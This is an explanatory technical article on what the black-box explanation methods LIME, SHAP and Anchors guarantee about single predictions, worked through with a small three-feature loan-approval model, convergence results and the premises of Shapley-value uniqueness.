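# What LIME, SHAP and Anchors guarantee about a model's predictions

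## Explaining one prediction of a black-box model

LIME, SHAP and Anchors explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model using only the model's inputs and outputs. All three make altered copies of the input, run the model on them, and summarise how the output changes. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a small linear formula that approximates the model near that input. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the prediction among the parts of the input, and Anchors finds a rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same.

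A model here is a function, written f, that takes the description of a case and returns an output. The description consists of features, which are recorded properties of the case, such as an applicant's income, a patient's age, or whether an e-mail contains a certain word. The output for one case is the model's prediction, even when it is not about the future, as with the breed of a dog in a photograph. Developers usually have a learning algorithm fit the function to past cases instead of writing it by hand. The result may be a neural network or a collection of several hundred decision trees, too large for anyone to read through and understand.

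An analyst who treats f as a black-box model can request its output for any input, which is called a query, but doesn't use its inner workings. These may be unavailable because another company owns the model and sells only access to it, or they may be visible but unhelpful.

### Local and model-agnostic explanations

A global explanation describes how f behaves across all its inputs, while a local explanation covers one output, such as the diagnosis of one patient. Local explanations can help because a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, say that any explanation should match the model's behaviour near the input being explained, and warn that this does not imply a match elsewhere. For instance, income might decide most loan applications but make no difference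 to an applicant with a recent bankruptcy.

The three methods are also model-agnostic, meaning that they work for any type of model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) calls a method model-specific if it works only for particular classes of model. Some model-specific methods, for example, need the gradients of a neural network and can't be used on a model without them.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that explaining a model without looking inside it gives developers more freedom. Developers can pick whichever model is most accurate, choose the form of explanation to suit the audience, and later replace the model without retraining the people who read the explanations. They can also compare two very different models. For example, the paper explains how two sentiment classifiers judged the sentence "This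 is not bad." One was a simple regression on single words, and the other was a neural network working on sentence embeddings (long lists of numbers that stand for the text). Both explanations were presented as weights on the same four words.

Explanations can also expose faults that a test score misses. In the LIME paper, a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was 94% accurate on messages held back from training. LIME's explanation of one prediction put weight on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-back messages came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so the fault could not show up in the accuracy figure.

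One reason to explain a lending model's predictions is legal. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, and *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites loans among the decisions at stake. Financial supervisors also want explanations, partly to detect unlawful discrimination and underpriced risk. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that the international body of insurance supervisors suggests insurers might deploy complex models on condition that they also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME and recognise the tools' limits. The form of the explanation matters to customers too. *Credit where credit is due* (2025), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority,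 tested whether people could spot errors in algorithm-assisted credit decisions. The method of explanation significantly changed how well they did, and its effect depended on whether the error was in the data or in the decision logic.

An explanation based on outputs alone may still not be good enough for such uses. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin conceded in their 2016 position paper that a black box may be unacceptable or even illegal where law or ethics requires exact explanations. Günther and colleagues doubt that local explanations in their current form could satisfy Article 86.

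### Words, image patches and value ranges

An explanation has to use terms that its reader understands, but people often can't interpret the numbers on which f operates. An image classifier receives three colour values for every pixel, and a text classifier may receive embeddings. The LIME paper therefore uses an interpretable representation, a list of components that a person can recognise and that are either present or absent. The components are words for text and super-pixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels) for images. For tables of data, the natural components are categories and ranges of values. For example, *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) gives a rule for a model of loans on the Lending Club website in which a FICO score (a common American credit score) of 649 or less means a bad loan.

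Lundberg and Lee (2017) write the same idea as a formula in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP. A string z′ of M zeros and ones records which of the M components are present, and a mapping hₓ turns the string back into an input that the model accepts. The subscript x marks the case being explained. A 1 keeps a component as it is in x, and a 0 removes it, so the string of all ones gives back x.

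The choice of components limits what an explanation can express. The LIME paper gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A list of present and absent patches can't explain that label, because the sepia tone runs through all of them.

### Altering the input and querying the model

Most models accept only complete inputs, so a method cannot simply remove a component. A loan model, for example, cannot score an applicant whose employment status is blank. The method has to replace the removed value with another, so it needs a perturbation distribution D from which to draw altered versions of the input. It then runs f on each altered input and summarizes the outputs in a form short enough to read.

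*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, in terms of three choices: how to remove features, which model behaviour to explain, and how to summarise each feature's influence. LIME and SHAP both explain the prediction itself. To summarise each feature's influence, LIME uses an additive model and SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain.

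The values that replace absent features deserve as much attention as the summary, because they determine which inputs the model is run on. For images, LIME greys out the absent patches, while Anchors lays another photograph over them. For text, Anchors replaces each absent word with a random word of the same part of speech, favouring words of similar meaning, so that the sentence stays coherent. For tables, it keeps the values named in the rule and draws the remaining values together from one row of real data.

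Some of these draws look unlike any input the model will receive in use. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin explained an image network's prediction of "beagle" using altered pictures that included dogs underwater and dogs with human bodies, and the network still predicted "beagle" with more than 90% confidence. They call this D "quite unrealistic" but find it instructive, since it shows that the network can predict "beagle" without features that people would consider essential to one. That seems reasonable for debugging the network, but less clearly so for learning how it treats ordinary photographs.

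### A loan model with three features

A very small model makes it possible to check every claim by hand. A bank's model looks at three yes/no features of an applicant, with 1 for yes and 0 for no: x1, a permanent job; x2, no missed payments; x3, an employer pension. It approves the loan (output 1) exactly when x1 and x2 are both 1, and it ignores x3. In symbols, f(x) = x1 · x2. These are all the inputs it can receive:

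| x1: permanent job | x2: no missed payments | x3: employer pension | Output f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

We will explain the approval of the applicant in the last row, (1,1,1). Suppose for now that the features are independent, and that half of all applicants have a permanent job, half have no missed payments, and half have a pension. (Real features depend on one another, which causes a good deal of trouble.) Under this assumption, each row has probability 1/8. Two rows end in approval, so the average output is 2/8, or 0.25.

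We learn very little about the model from its approval of (1,1,1) alone. Eight rows with two possible outputs each allow 2⁸ = 256 different models, and 128 of them approve this applicant. Günther and colleagues judge an explanation by how it narrows down the models that make the same prediction. They count it as non-trivial if it rules out at least one of these models, and as informative only if the remaining models form a simpler collection than before.

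For this applicant the three kinds of explanation would take the following shapes.

- A linear surrogate is a formula g(x) = w0 + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3 that someone fits so that its values come close to the model's outputs around (1,1,1). Each weight gives the change in g, which may differ from the change in f, when that feature goes from no to yes.
- An additive attribution is a list of three numbers, one for each feature, that a reader takes as the features' shares in the prediction. In SHAP's version they add up to 0.75, the gap between the applicant's output of 1 and the average of 0.25.
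- A rule has the form "if these features have these values, the model approves", with the values taken from the applicant. It comes with a claim about how often the model really does approve when D supplies the remaining features.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME in 2016. Lundberg and Lee, then also at the University of Washington, published SHAP in 2017 and treated LIME as a member of the same family of additive attributions, with settings that had been chosen heuristically. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had become dissatisfied with linear explanations, published Anchors in 2018. They had already explained the problem in a 2016 workshop paper, *Nothing Else Matters*. A linear explanation may be accurate near the case, but its reader cannot tell how far "near" extends. Their alternative was a rule that states which cases it covers. For a model that predicts incomes, one such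 rule was that if a person has no education beyond high school, the model will almost always predict a salary of $50,000 or less.

### Four questions about a guarantee

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) proposes treating an explanation as a statistic, like a mean or a p-value. An explanation reduces a complicated object to a few numbers, which depend on the function f, a distribution and the data point x. A statistic can be mathematically correct and still mislead people who take it as the answer to a different question. So before relying on a guarantee about an explanation, a reader should ask what quantity it concerns, over which distribution it holds, whether it is exact or holds only with some probability, and whether it is about the model or the world.

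The weight in a surrogate, the share in an attribution and the success rate of a rule are different quantities, though people use all three to say that a feature "matters". Bordt and colleagues think that a rule like those Anchors produces has a clear meaning, roughly that similar cases should receive the same label, but that attributions have no such clear meaning. Many methods are meant to measure a feature's importance, but their results differ too much for them all to be measuring the same thing. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report an earlier comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features in the same order.

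Changing the distribution can change the attributions even when the model stays the same. Suppose that 80% of the bank's applicants have a permanent job and 80% have no missed payments, still independently. The average output is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the attributions for the applicant (1,1,1) sum to 0.36 instead of the earlier 0.75. Both totals are correct, but they compare the applicant with different populations, so a list of attributions is incomplete without its distribution. Sarpong and Commey make the general point that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

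Whether a result is exact depends largely on the number of features. The loan model has only eight possible inputs, so eight queries are enough to describe it completely. Thirty yes/no features would give more than a billion possible inputs, so in practice the methods rely on samples, which can mislead. An analyst who estimated the loan model's average output from 100 random applicants would typically miss the true value of 0.25 by about 0.04. A theorem about an exact quantity does not necessarily apply to a program's estimate of it. Anchors accounts for sampling error in its guarantee by setting a limit on the chance that an unlucky sample leads it to accept a bad rule.

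People who read an explanation of a model can easily mistake it for an explanation of the world. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, contrast two users of SHAP who may need different explanations. An applicant turned down by a bank wants to know how the bank's model works, because that model made the decision. A biologist who fits a model to find out which genes govern the response to a cancer drug cares little about the model itself, since many others would have fitted the data equally well.

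In the loan example, f does not use the employer pension, so an explanation that gives the pension no credit is right about f. This is not evidence that pensions are unrelated to repaying loans. The same caution applies to the features that f does use. If an applicant with a clean payment record moves from temporary work to a permanent job, the model's output changes from 0 to 1, but no number of queries to f can show whether she has become more likely to repay.

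## LIME: a weighted linear fit around the input

To explain the prediction f(x), LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

L measures how badly g fits f on altered copies of x, and near copies count for more than distant ones. Ω measures how complicated g is. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the objective so that g could also be a decision tree or a list of rules, but they worked with linear formulas. For these, L is a weighted sum of squared errors:

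L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy and z′ is its string of zeros and ones. The weight πₓ(z) is an exponential kernel, exp(−dist(x, z)² / width²), which is 1 for a copy identical to x and shrinks as the distance grows. KernelSHAP, a way of computing SHAP's attributions, solves a very similar regression with different weights.

In the 2016 paper, Ω is zero for formulas with at most K non-zero weights and infinite for all others, so g can have at most K. Finding the best K components exactly would take too long, so LIME selects K of them with the Lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to zero, and then refits their weights by ordinary least squares. When f is a classifier, g approximates the probability of one class (or a 0/1 output), and LIME explains each class separately.

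### From a row of data to a list of weights

The LIME software handles tables of data in a way that the general formula doesn't reveal. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out its default procedure for numerical features:

1. Cut each feature into four bins, so that each bin holds a quarter of some reference data.
2. Create 5,000 samples. For every feature, pick one of the four bins at random, then draw a value from a bell curve cut off at the edges of that bin.
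3. Query the model on each sample.
4. Replace each feature of the sample by 1 if it landed in the same bin as the applicant's value, and by 0 if it didn't.
5. Weight each sample by exp(−m / 2ν²), where m is the number of features that landed in a different bin and ν is the kernel width.
6. Fit a linear formula to the outputs by weighted least squares, with a small penalty on large weights (ridge regression).
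7. Show the user the largest weights, each with its range, such as "income between 30,000 and 45,000".

In step 2 the program draws each feature independently, so the samples don't preserve correlations between features in the reference data. If two features are strongly correlated there, some samples combine values that rarely occur together.

Published accounts of the default width disagree. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives ν = √(0.75d), where d is the number of features, while the earlier *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives 0.75d. With ten features, the first formula gives 2.7 and the second 7.5. The kernel in the original LIME paper also lacks the factor 2, so the same number means a different width there. Anyone who wants to reproduce an explanation should take the width from the version of the code that produced it.

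With either width, the fit is much less local than LIME's name suggests. If the width is √(0.75d), a sample that differs from the applicant in every feature has weight exp(−2/3), or 0.51, however many features there are. If the width is 0.75d and there are ten features, that sample has weight 0.91. The samples also aren't concentrated around the applicant. With ten features and four bins each, a sample has a one in 4¹⁰ chance, about one in a million, of matching the applicant's bin on all ten, so a run of 5,000 samples will almost certainly contain no such match.

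### The approved loan applicant

Take the loan model f(x) = x1 · x2 and the approved applicant (1,1,1), and for now give all samples equal weight. Yes/no features need no bins, and each comes out "yes" in half of the samples. All eight inputs then turn up equally often, and the best linear fit is

g(x) = −0.25 + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0·x3.

When LIME draws the features independently and weights all samples equally, each feature's weight is the average output of the samples that share the applicant's value for that feature minus the average output of the rest. Half of the samples with a permanent job end in approval and none of those without one do, so the job's weight is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The payment record's weight is 0.5 by the same calculation. A quarter of the samples with a pension end in approval, as do a quarter of those without one, so the pension's weight is 0.

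| x1: permanent job | x2: no missed payments | Model f | Surrogate g | f − g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The surrogate gives 0.75 for the applicant, the input it is meant to explain, where the model gives 1. It is also off by 0.25 everywhere else. The fitting worked correctly, since no linear formula does better on these samples. LIME guarantees the best fit on its samples, but its objective doesn't require that fit to be exact at x.

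The weight of 0.5 also differs from the effect on this applicant, whose output would drop by 1 if she lost her permanent job. The surrogate's drop is 0.5 because half of the samples have missed payments, and for them the job makes no difference. The weight is therefore an average over the samples, most of which are unlike her.

Applying the kernel with ν = √(0.75 · 3) = 1.5 barely changes the fit. The weights on the job and the record rise to 0.56, the intercept falls to −0.31, and the surrogate's output for the applicant is 0.80.

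Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how faithful the surrogate is on the samples and showing the result to the user. In the equal-weights fit, g accounts for two thirds of the variance of the model's outputs. A reader could tell from this figure that g is a rough approximation, but not where it goes wrong.

### What the weights converge to

LIME's weights depend on random samples, but Garreau and von Luxburg proved that they converge to fixed values as the number of samples n grows, and gave an explicit formula for those values. Their main theorem covers the default procedure for numerical features, provided that the model's outputs are bounded, the input lies within the range of the bins, and the fit uses no ridge penalty or preselection of features. In practice, the default ridge penalty has almost no effect with 5,000 samples and a reasonably wide kernel.

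The proof starts from the standard solution of a weighted least-squares problem, (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ZᵀWy, where Z holds the zeros and ones, W the kernel weights and y the model's outputs. Apart from a factor of n that cancels, ZᵀWZ and ZᵀWy are averages over independent samples, so both approach their expected values. When the kernel is very wide, the limit for feature j is

βⱼ = p/(p − 1) · (E[f | feature j is in the applicant's bin] − E[f]),

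where p is the number of bins. For the loan example p = 2, and the job's weight comes out as 2 · (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5, as before.

The theorem also gives the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy, but this number is of little practical use. It grows with the seventh power of the number of features and the eighth power of the number of bins. For the loan model with a very wide kernel, guaranteeing with 95% probability that the whole set of weights is within 0.1 of its limit requires about 11 trillion samples. Yet a run of 5,000 samples is typically off by less than 0.01 on each weight. The paper's experiments with 10 and 20 features also matched the formula closely at that sample size.

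Several reassuring properties follow from the explicit limit.

- Features that the model ignores get weight 0, up to sampling noise. The proof relies on LIME drawing the features independently. In an experiment on wine data with a model that didn't use the last six features, those six weights hovered around zero.
- For a linear model, each weight is proportional to the model's own coefficient for that feature.
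- The explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. A random forest is an average of trees, so LIME's explanation of the forest is the average of its explanations of the trees.
- If the outputs of two models never differ by much, their explanations don't differ by much either.

The result on linear models is limited because the constant of proportionality differs from feature to feature and can be negative or zero. The constant is the average value drawn in the applicant's bin minus the average of the other bins' averages.

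For example, suppose a bank's score is income in thousands divided by 100, and the values drawn in the four income bins average 15, 30, 45 and 90. LIME's weight for income is then −0.4 for an applicant in the lowest bin, −0.2 in the next, 0 in the third and 0.6 in the top one. The negative weights make sense, because a low income counts against an applicant compared with the other bins. But an applicant in the third bin would wrongly conclude from the zero that income played no part in the score, when the score depends only on income. A feature with a weight of 0 may therefore still affect the model's score, although a feature the model ignores always gets a weight of 0.

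Garreau and von Luxburg produced the same cancellation in an experiment. They explained one prediction of a linear model with ten features, using reference data spread evenly between −10 and 10. With four bins per feature the weights were clearly different from zero, but with five bins all ten fell to almost zero because the input was in the middle bin of every feature. Their earlier paper, which assumed normally distributed data and measured distance between the actual values, showed that a poor choice of kernel width could also make LIME miss an important feature. It also showed that the surrogate's error at the input generally stays above zero, even when the model is linear and however many samples LIME uses.

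### When weights change sign, jump or appear from nowhere

For nonlinear models, the kernel width can determine whether a feature counts for or against a prediction. Garreau and von Luxburg found that one feature in the wine data had a negative weight at some widths and a positive weight at others. They call this worrying because a user who trusts the output would draw opposite conclusions depending on the width.

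A variation on the loan model shows why this happens. Suppose a second bank approves applicants who have both a clean record and a pension only if they also have a permanent job, and approves everyone else only if they don't have one. The job helps our applicant (1,1,1), who would be refused without it. But only a quarter of the samples have both a clean record and a pension, so with equal weights LIME gives the job a coefficient of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. At ν = 1.5 the coefficient is still −0.38, and it becomes positive only when the width falls below about 0.75, half the default.

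Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a wide kernel and consider the default satisfactory because it is well above the small widths at which signs tend to change. A wide kernel makes the explanation more stable, but it can still be wrong about the applicant, as with the second bank, where it consistently gives the wrong sign. With a narrow kernel, few samples carry any weight, and the theorem requires far more samples.

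They also state that every weight tends to zero as the kernel narrows. That can't be true of the fit without a penalty, because their own formula for linear models doesn't contain the kernel width. In the first bank's model, the unpenalised weights on the job and the record rise towards 1, the exact amount by which the model's output would fall if the applicant lost either. Their plots do show weights at zero for tiny widths, probably because the ridge penalty in the default code dominates once hardly any samples count.

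LIME's samples depend only on which bins the applicant falls into, so two applicants in the same bins get the same explanation apart from noise, even if the model treats them differently. But two applicants on either side of a bin's edge may get very different explanations. In the income example, income gets a weight of 0 for a person just below the top edge of the third bin and 0.6 for someone who earns slightly more, although the model's scores for the two are almost equal. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that such jumps may explain the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola observed in 2018, when similar inputs received dissimilar explanations.

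LIME has another fault that shows up with decision trees, whose outputs are flat over whole regions and then change suddenly. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a tree with two inputs on a function that was flat apart from one bump. At points far from the bump, where the tree's output didn't change, LIME still gave the first feature a large positive weight because those points shared the bump's bin on that feature. The kernel counts the bins that differ, not distance within the data, so it treats a far-off region as near if it shares the input's bins on enough features. They expect the effect to fade when there are many features, because such matches become rarer.

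The same thing happens in the loan model. One refused applicant has a permanent job, a pension and a history of missed payments, (1,0,1). She would be refused with or without the job, but LIME still gives it a weight of 0.44 in her favour at ν = 1.5, because LIME also samples people with clean records, for whom the job matters.

### Text and images

For text, LIME makes each altered copy by keeping a random selection of the message's distinct words, without using bins or reference data. It first draws how many words to keep, with every number equally likely, and then draws which ones. Ribeiro and colleagues measure distance with cosine distance between word lists for text and Euclidean distance for images.

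The difference in sampling affects how local the fit is. About one in ten sampled copies of a ten-word message lacks exactly one word, so the regression includes many near neighbours. For a table with ten features and four bins per feature, only about 3 samples in 100,000 differ from the input in exactly one bin. The jumps at bin edges and the cancellation between bins can't occur for text. The theorems above cover only tables, but Mardaoui and Garreau extended the theory to text in 2021, and Garreau and Mardaoui extended it to images the same year.

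### Noise between runs, and some repairs

Running LIME twice on the same prediction gives two different lists of weights, because each run draws new samples. Garreau and von Luxburg usually repeat each explanation 100 times and report the spread. For the loan model, the spread can be calculated directly. Each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n, where n is the number of samples, which gives 0.05 with 100 samples and 0.007 with 5,000.

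Even noise of 0.007 can change what the user reads. The job and the record have the same limit, 0.5, so a chart sorted by size puts the job first in about half of the runs and the record first in the rest. If the user has asked for a single feature (K = 1), LIME returns only whichever of the two comes first in that run. More samples wouldn't make the order stable, because the two limits are equal.

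Different faults call for different repairs.

- More samples reduce the noise, and four times as many halve it. The weights then settle more tightly on their limit, including a limit of the wrong sign.
- Thinner bins tie the explanation more closely to the applicant's actual values. The R package iml uses no bins at all, which removes the edges, while localModel builds bins separately for each input. Garreau and von Luxburg cite a result that LIME without bins comes close to methods based on the model's gradient.
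- A kernel that measures distance between actual values, and not only between bins, could weaken the false weights that trees produce. Garreau and von Luxburg propose this but did not test it on trees.
- MAPLE, a related method from 2018, trains a random forest to imitate f and treats two inputs as neighbours if they often end up in the same leaf of its trees. The model's own behaviour then helps to define what counts as near.

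None of these changes guarantees that the surrogate returns the model's own output at the input.

### Requiring the surrogate to match the prediction

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) accept a linear explanation only if it gives exactly f(x) at the input x and has at most K non-zero weights, counting the intercept. They call the exact match at x "anchoring", which is unrelated to the rules that Anchors produces. They code each feature as +1 or −1 and scale the outputs to lie between −1 and 1, so their method covers both yes/no decisions and numerical scores such as an interest rate.

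Koriche and colleagues also change the explanation's goal from high fidelity to low relevance error. LIME's surrogate has high fidelity if it matches f across the samples. Relevance error is how far the model's outputs differ from f(x), on average, across all the inputs to which the explanation gives the same value as it gives x. For a yes/no model, it is the share of those inputs that receive the opposite decision. An explanation with a relevance error of 0.02 thus picks out a group of cases like the applicant's, and the model gives 98% of them the same decision as the applicant.

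Finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is extremely hard. Koriche and colleagues prove that the problem is NP^PP-hard for neural networks, meaning it combines a search over sets of features with a count over exponentially many inputs. Even checking whether a given explanation meets a target is a hard counting problem. The proof is difficult partly because a linear formula can give the same value to very different inputs. With weights (1, 1, 0), for instance, the inputs (+1, −1, +1) and (−1, +1, +1) both give 0, although they differ on both features with nonzero weights.

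Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise the fidelity error, the average squared gap between explanation and model divided by four, and keep the exact match as a constraint. They draw samples by flipping each feature of x with a fixed probability, which a parameter σ controls. At σ = 0 each feature flips half of the time, and at σ = 1 about 27% of the time. For any explanation that matches the model at x, they prove that

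relevance error ≤ (1 + e^−σ)^K · fidelity error.

With K = 5, the factor is 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3. The inequality holds in only one direction, so an explanation can have a low relevance error and still fit badly elsewhere.

The paper offers two ways to find the weights. Mixed-integer programming searches for the best fit on the samples and can prove that it has found it. Iterative hard thresholding repeatedly improves the fit a little and then moves to the nearest formula that satisfies both constraints. It is much faster, but its guarantee is very loose. For K = 5 and σ = 1, the bound on the relevance error is about 2,500 times the best achievable fidelity error. Since the relevance error can't exceed 1, the bound is informative only if that fidelity error is below 0.0004.

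In their experiments no dataset came close to that, and the lowest average fidelity error was 0.001. They trained neural networks on 16 public datasets and explained ten predictions of each, with K = 5, σ = 1 and 5,000 samples. The fast method did far better than its guarantee, and its fidelity errors matched the exact solver's to three decimal places on 12 of the 16 datasets. It took less than 0.15 seconds per explanation even with 1,652 features. The exact solver proved its answer optimal in every case with up to 69 features, but it almost always hit its two-minute limit on the larger datasets.

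With default settings and the same samples, LIME's surrogate differed from the model's output at the input in all 160 cases. The average gap ranged from 0.026 on a dataset of medical charges to 0.783 on the Nomao dataset, where the two possible outputs are only 2 apart. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the gap was more than 1, so the surrogate's value was closer to the opposite decision than to the one being explained. MAPLE's surrogate differed from the model's output in 84% of cases and often used far more than five weights.

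LIME sometimes fit the samples better. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, its fidelity error was 0.094, compared with 0.104 for the exact solver. Koriche and colleagues attribute this to the missing constraint, because LIME's advantage was larger where its gap at the input was larger, with a correlation of 0.92. Although LIME can choose from more formulas, it had the higher fidelity error in 56 of the 160 cases. Koriche and colleagues also report that both of their methods consistently had lower relevance error than LIME as they varied K, σ and the number of samples. LIME wasn't designed to do well on that measure, so this is a weaker point against it than the gap at the input.

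An exact match has a cost of its own, which the loan model makes visible. If g must give the applicant (1,1,1) exactly 1, and may use an intercept and all three features, the best fit with equally weighted samples is

g(x) = −0.375 + 0.625·x1 + 0.625·x2 + 0.125·x3.

The pension now has a weight of 0.125, although the model ignores it and LIME's unconstrained fit gave it 0. This is because spreading the required correction over every available term, including the pension, worsens the fit elsewhere the least. With K = 3, the pension drops out and the formula becomes −1/3 + 2/3·x1 + 2/3·x2, which is still exact for the applicant. Its mean squared error over the eight inputs is 0.083, compared with 0.078 for the formula that includes the pension and 0.063 for LIME's.

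## SHAP: dividing a prediction by Shapley values

LIME's surrogate gave the approved loan applicant 0.75, but the model gave her 1. SHAP rules out such a mismatch by dividing the entire difference between the model's output for her and its average output, 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, among her features.

The method of division comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how people who earn something together might share it. A game consists of players and a function v that gives a payoff v(S) for every possible group of players S, called a coalition. In SHAP, the players are the features, and v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from the input being explained and the others take random values.

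For the applicant (1,1,1), the empty coalition has a payoff of 0.25, the average output over all applicants. Fixing only her permanent job raises the average to 0.5, because half of all applicants have a clean payment record. Fixing only her clean record also gives 0.5, and fixing both gives 1. Fixing the pension as well never changes the payoff.

### Sharing out the loan approval

The Shapley value of feature i is

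φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where M is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over all coalitions S that don't contain i. The difference on the right is what feature i adds when it joins S. The fraction is the probability that, if the features join one at a time in random order, exactly the members of S come before i. A Shapley value is therefore a feature's average gain over all possible orders.

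For the permanent job, the calculation has four terms.

| Features already fixed | v before the job joins | v after | Gain | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.083 |
| record | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/6 | 0.083 |
| pension | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1/6 | 0.042 |
| record and pension | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.167 |

The products add up to 0.375. The same calculation also gives 0.375 for the record, and it gives 0 for the pension because all its gains are zero. The three attributions add up to 0.75, as they should.

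The order matters because the job and the record lead to approval only together. Whichever joins first adds 0.25, and the other then adds 0.5. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets the average, 0.375.

### The uniqueness theorem

Other researchers had already explained predictions with Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee describe three earlier methods, one of which retrains the model on every subset of the features. Their own paper added a theorem that only one additive attribution has certain desirable properties, namely the Shapley values. It rests on these premises:

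- The explanation has the additive form g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁′ + … + φₘzₘ′, where the string z′ marks which features are present.
- Someone has already fixed what it means for a feature to be absent, and so has fixed v.
- Local accuracy: when all of the input's features are present, g gives exactly f(x). Since φ₀ is the average prediction, the attributions add up to f(x) minus that average.
- Missingness: a component that is absent from the input itself gets an attribution of zero. An example is a word that doesn't occur in the e-mail being explained.
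- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition, its attribution doesn't fall.

Missingness guarantees a zero for components that the input lacks, not for features that the model ignores. The loan applicant has a value for every feature, so the property has no effect here. The pension's zero follows from the other properties.

Consistency rules out some methods that people have used. Suppose the bank adds 0.1 to the score of anyone with a permanent job, so that f(x) = x1·x2 + 0.1·x1. The job now adds 0.05 more to every coalition, and its Shapley value rises from 0.375 to 0.425. An older method for decision trees follows the applicant's path from the top of the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average output at its split. If the bank's old tree split on the record first and the new tree splits on the job first, the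 job's credit falls from 0.5 to 0.3, although the job now matters more. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, demonstrated the same fault with a model that combined fever and cough, and found it in the standard importance measures of popular tree packages.

The theorem draws on two older results. Shapley proved in 1953 that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, players who contribute equally to every coalition get equal shares (symmetry), a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares in a sum of two games are the sums of the shares in each. Young showed in 1985 that a condition close to consistency can replace the last two.

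Young's conditions are strong enough to settle the loan example without the formula:

1. If a feature adds the same amounts to every coalition in two models, consistency applies in both directions, so the feature must get the same attribution in both.
2. In a model with constant output no feature ever adds anything. By symmetry all the attributions are equal, and by local accuracy they add up to zero, so each one is zero.
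3. The pension never adds anything in the bank's model either, so it too must get zero.
4. The job and the record have to share 0.75. They are interchangeable, so symmetry gives each of them 0.375.

Lundberg and Lee leave symmetry off their list and state that it is redundant in their setting, but the properties as printed don't imply it. Suppose an analyst always adds the features in the order job, record, pension, and credits each with the gain it brings. The attributions are then 0.25, 0.5 and 0. They add up to 0.75, and they meet consistency, because a feature that adds at least as much to every coalition in one model as in another also adds at least as much to the features that precede it in this order. The older tree method failed consistency only because its order changed with the tree. The theorem therefore needs symmetry as an extra premise. Most people would accept it, but someone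 who knows that the job came before the payment record might have reason to prefer a fixed order.

### What the uniqueness does not settle

The theorem identifies the only acceptable division for a given game, but the analyst still has to choose the game. Sarpong and Commey write that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. The table compares the loan applicant with the two populations considered earlier and adds two comparisons, each with a single person.

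| Comparison | Job | Record | Pension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random applicants, half with each feature | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Random applicants, 80% with a job and 80% with a clean record | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.36 |
| One applicant with none of the three features | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| One applicant with a clean record and a pension but no permanent job | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All four rows are Shapley values and satisfy every premise of the theorem. The last row gives her clean record no credit because the person she is compared with also has one. When features depend on one another, the analyst must also choose between a marginal and a conditional value function, which generally give different attributions.

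An analyst may also reject one of the premises. Li, Yu and Low (2026) point out in *Adalina* that some applications don't need the attributions to add up to a fixed total. Dropping that condition allows a wider family, the semi-values, which includes the Banzhaf value, a plain average of a feature's gains over all coalitions. For the loan model, the Banzhaf and Shapley values happen to be the same. If the bank also required a pension, each feature would have a Shapley value of 0.292 and a Banzhaf value of 0.281, and only the Shapley values would add up to the full gap of 0.875.

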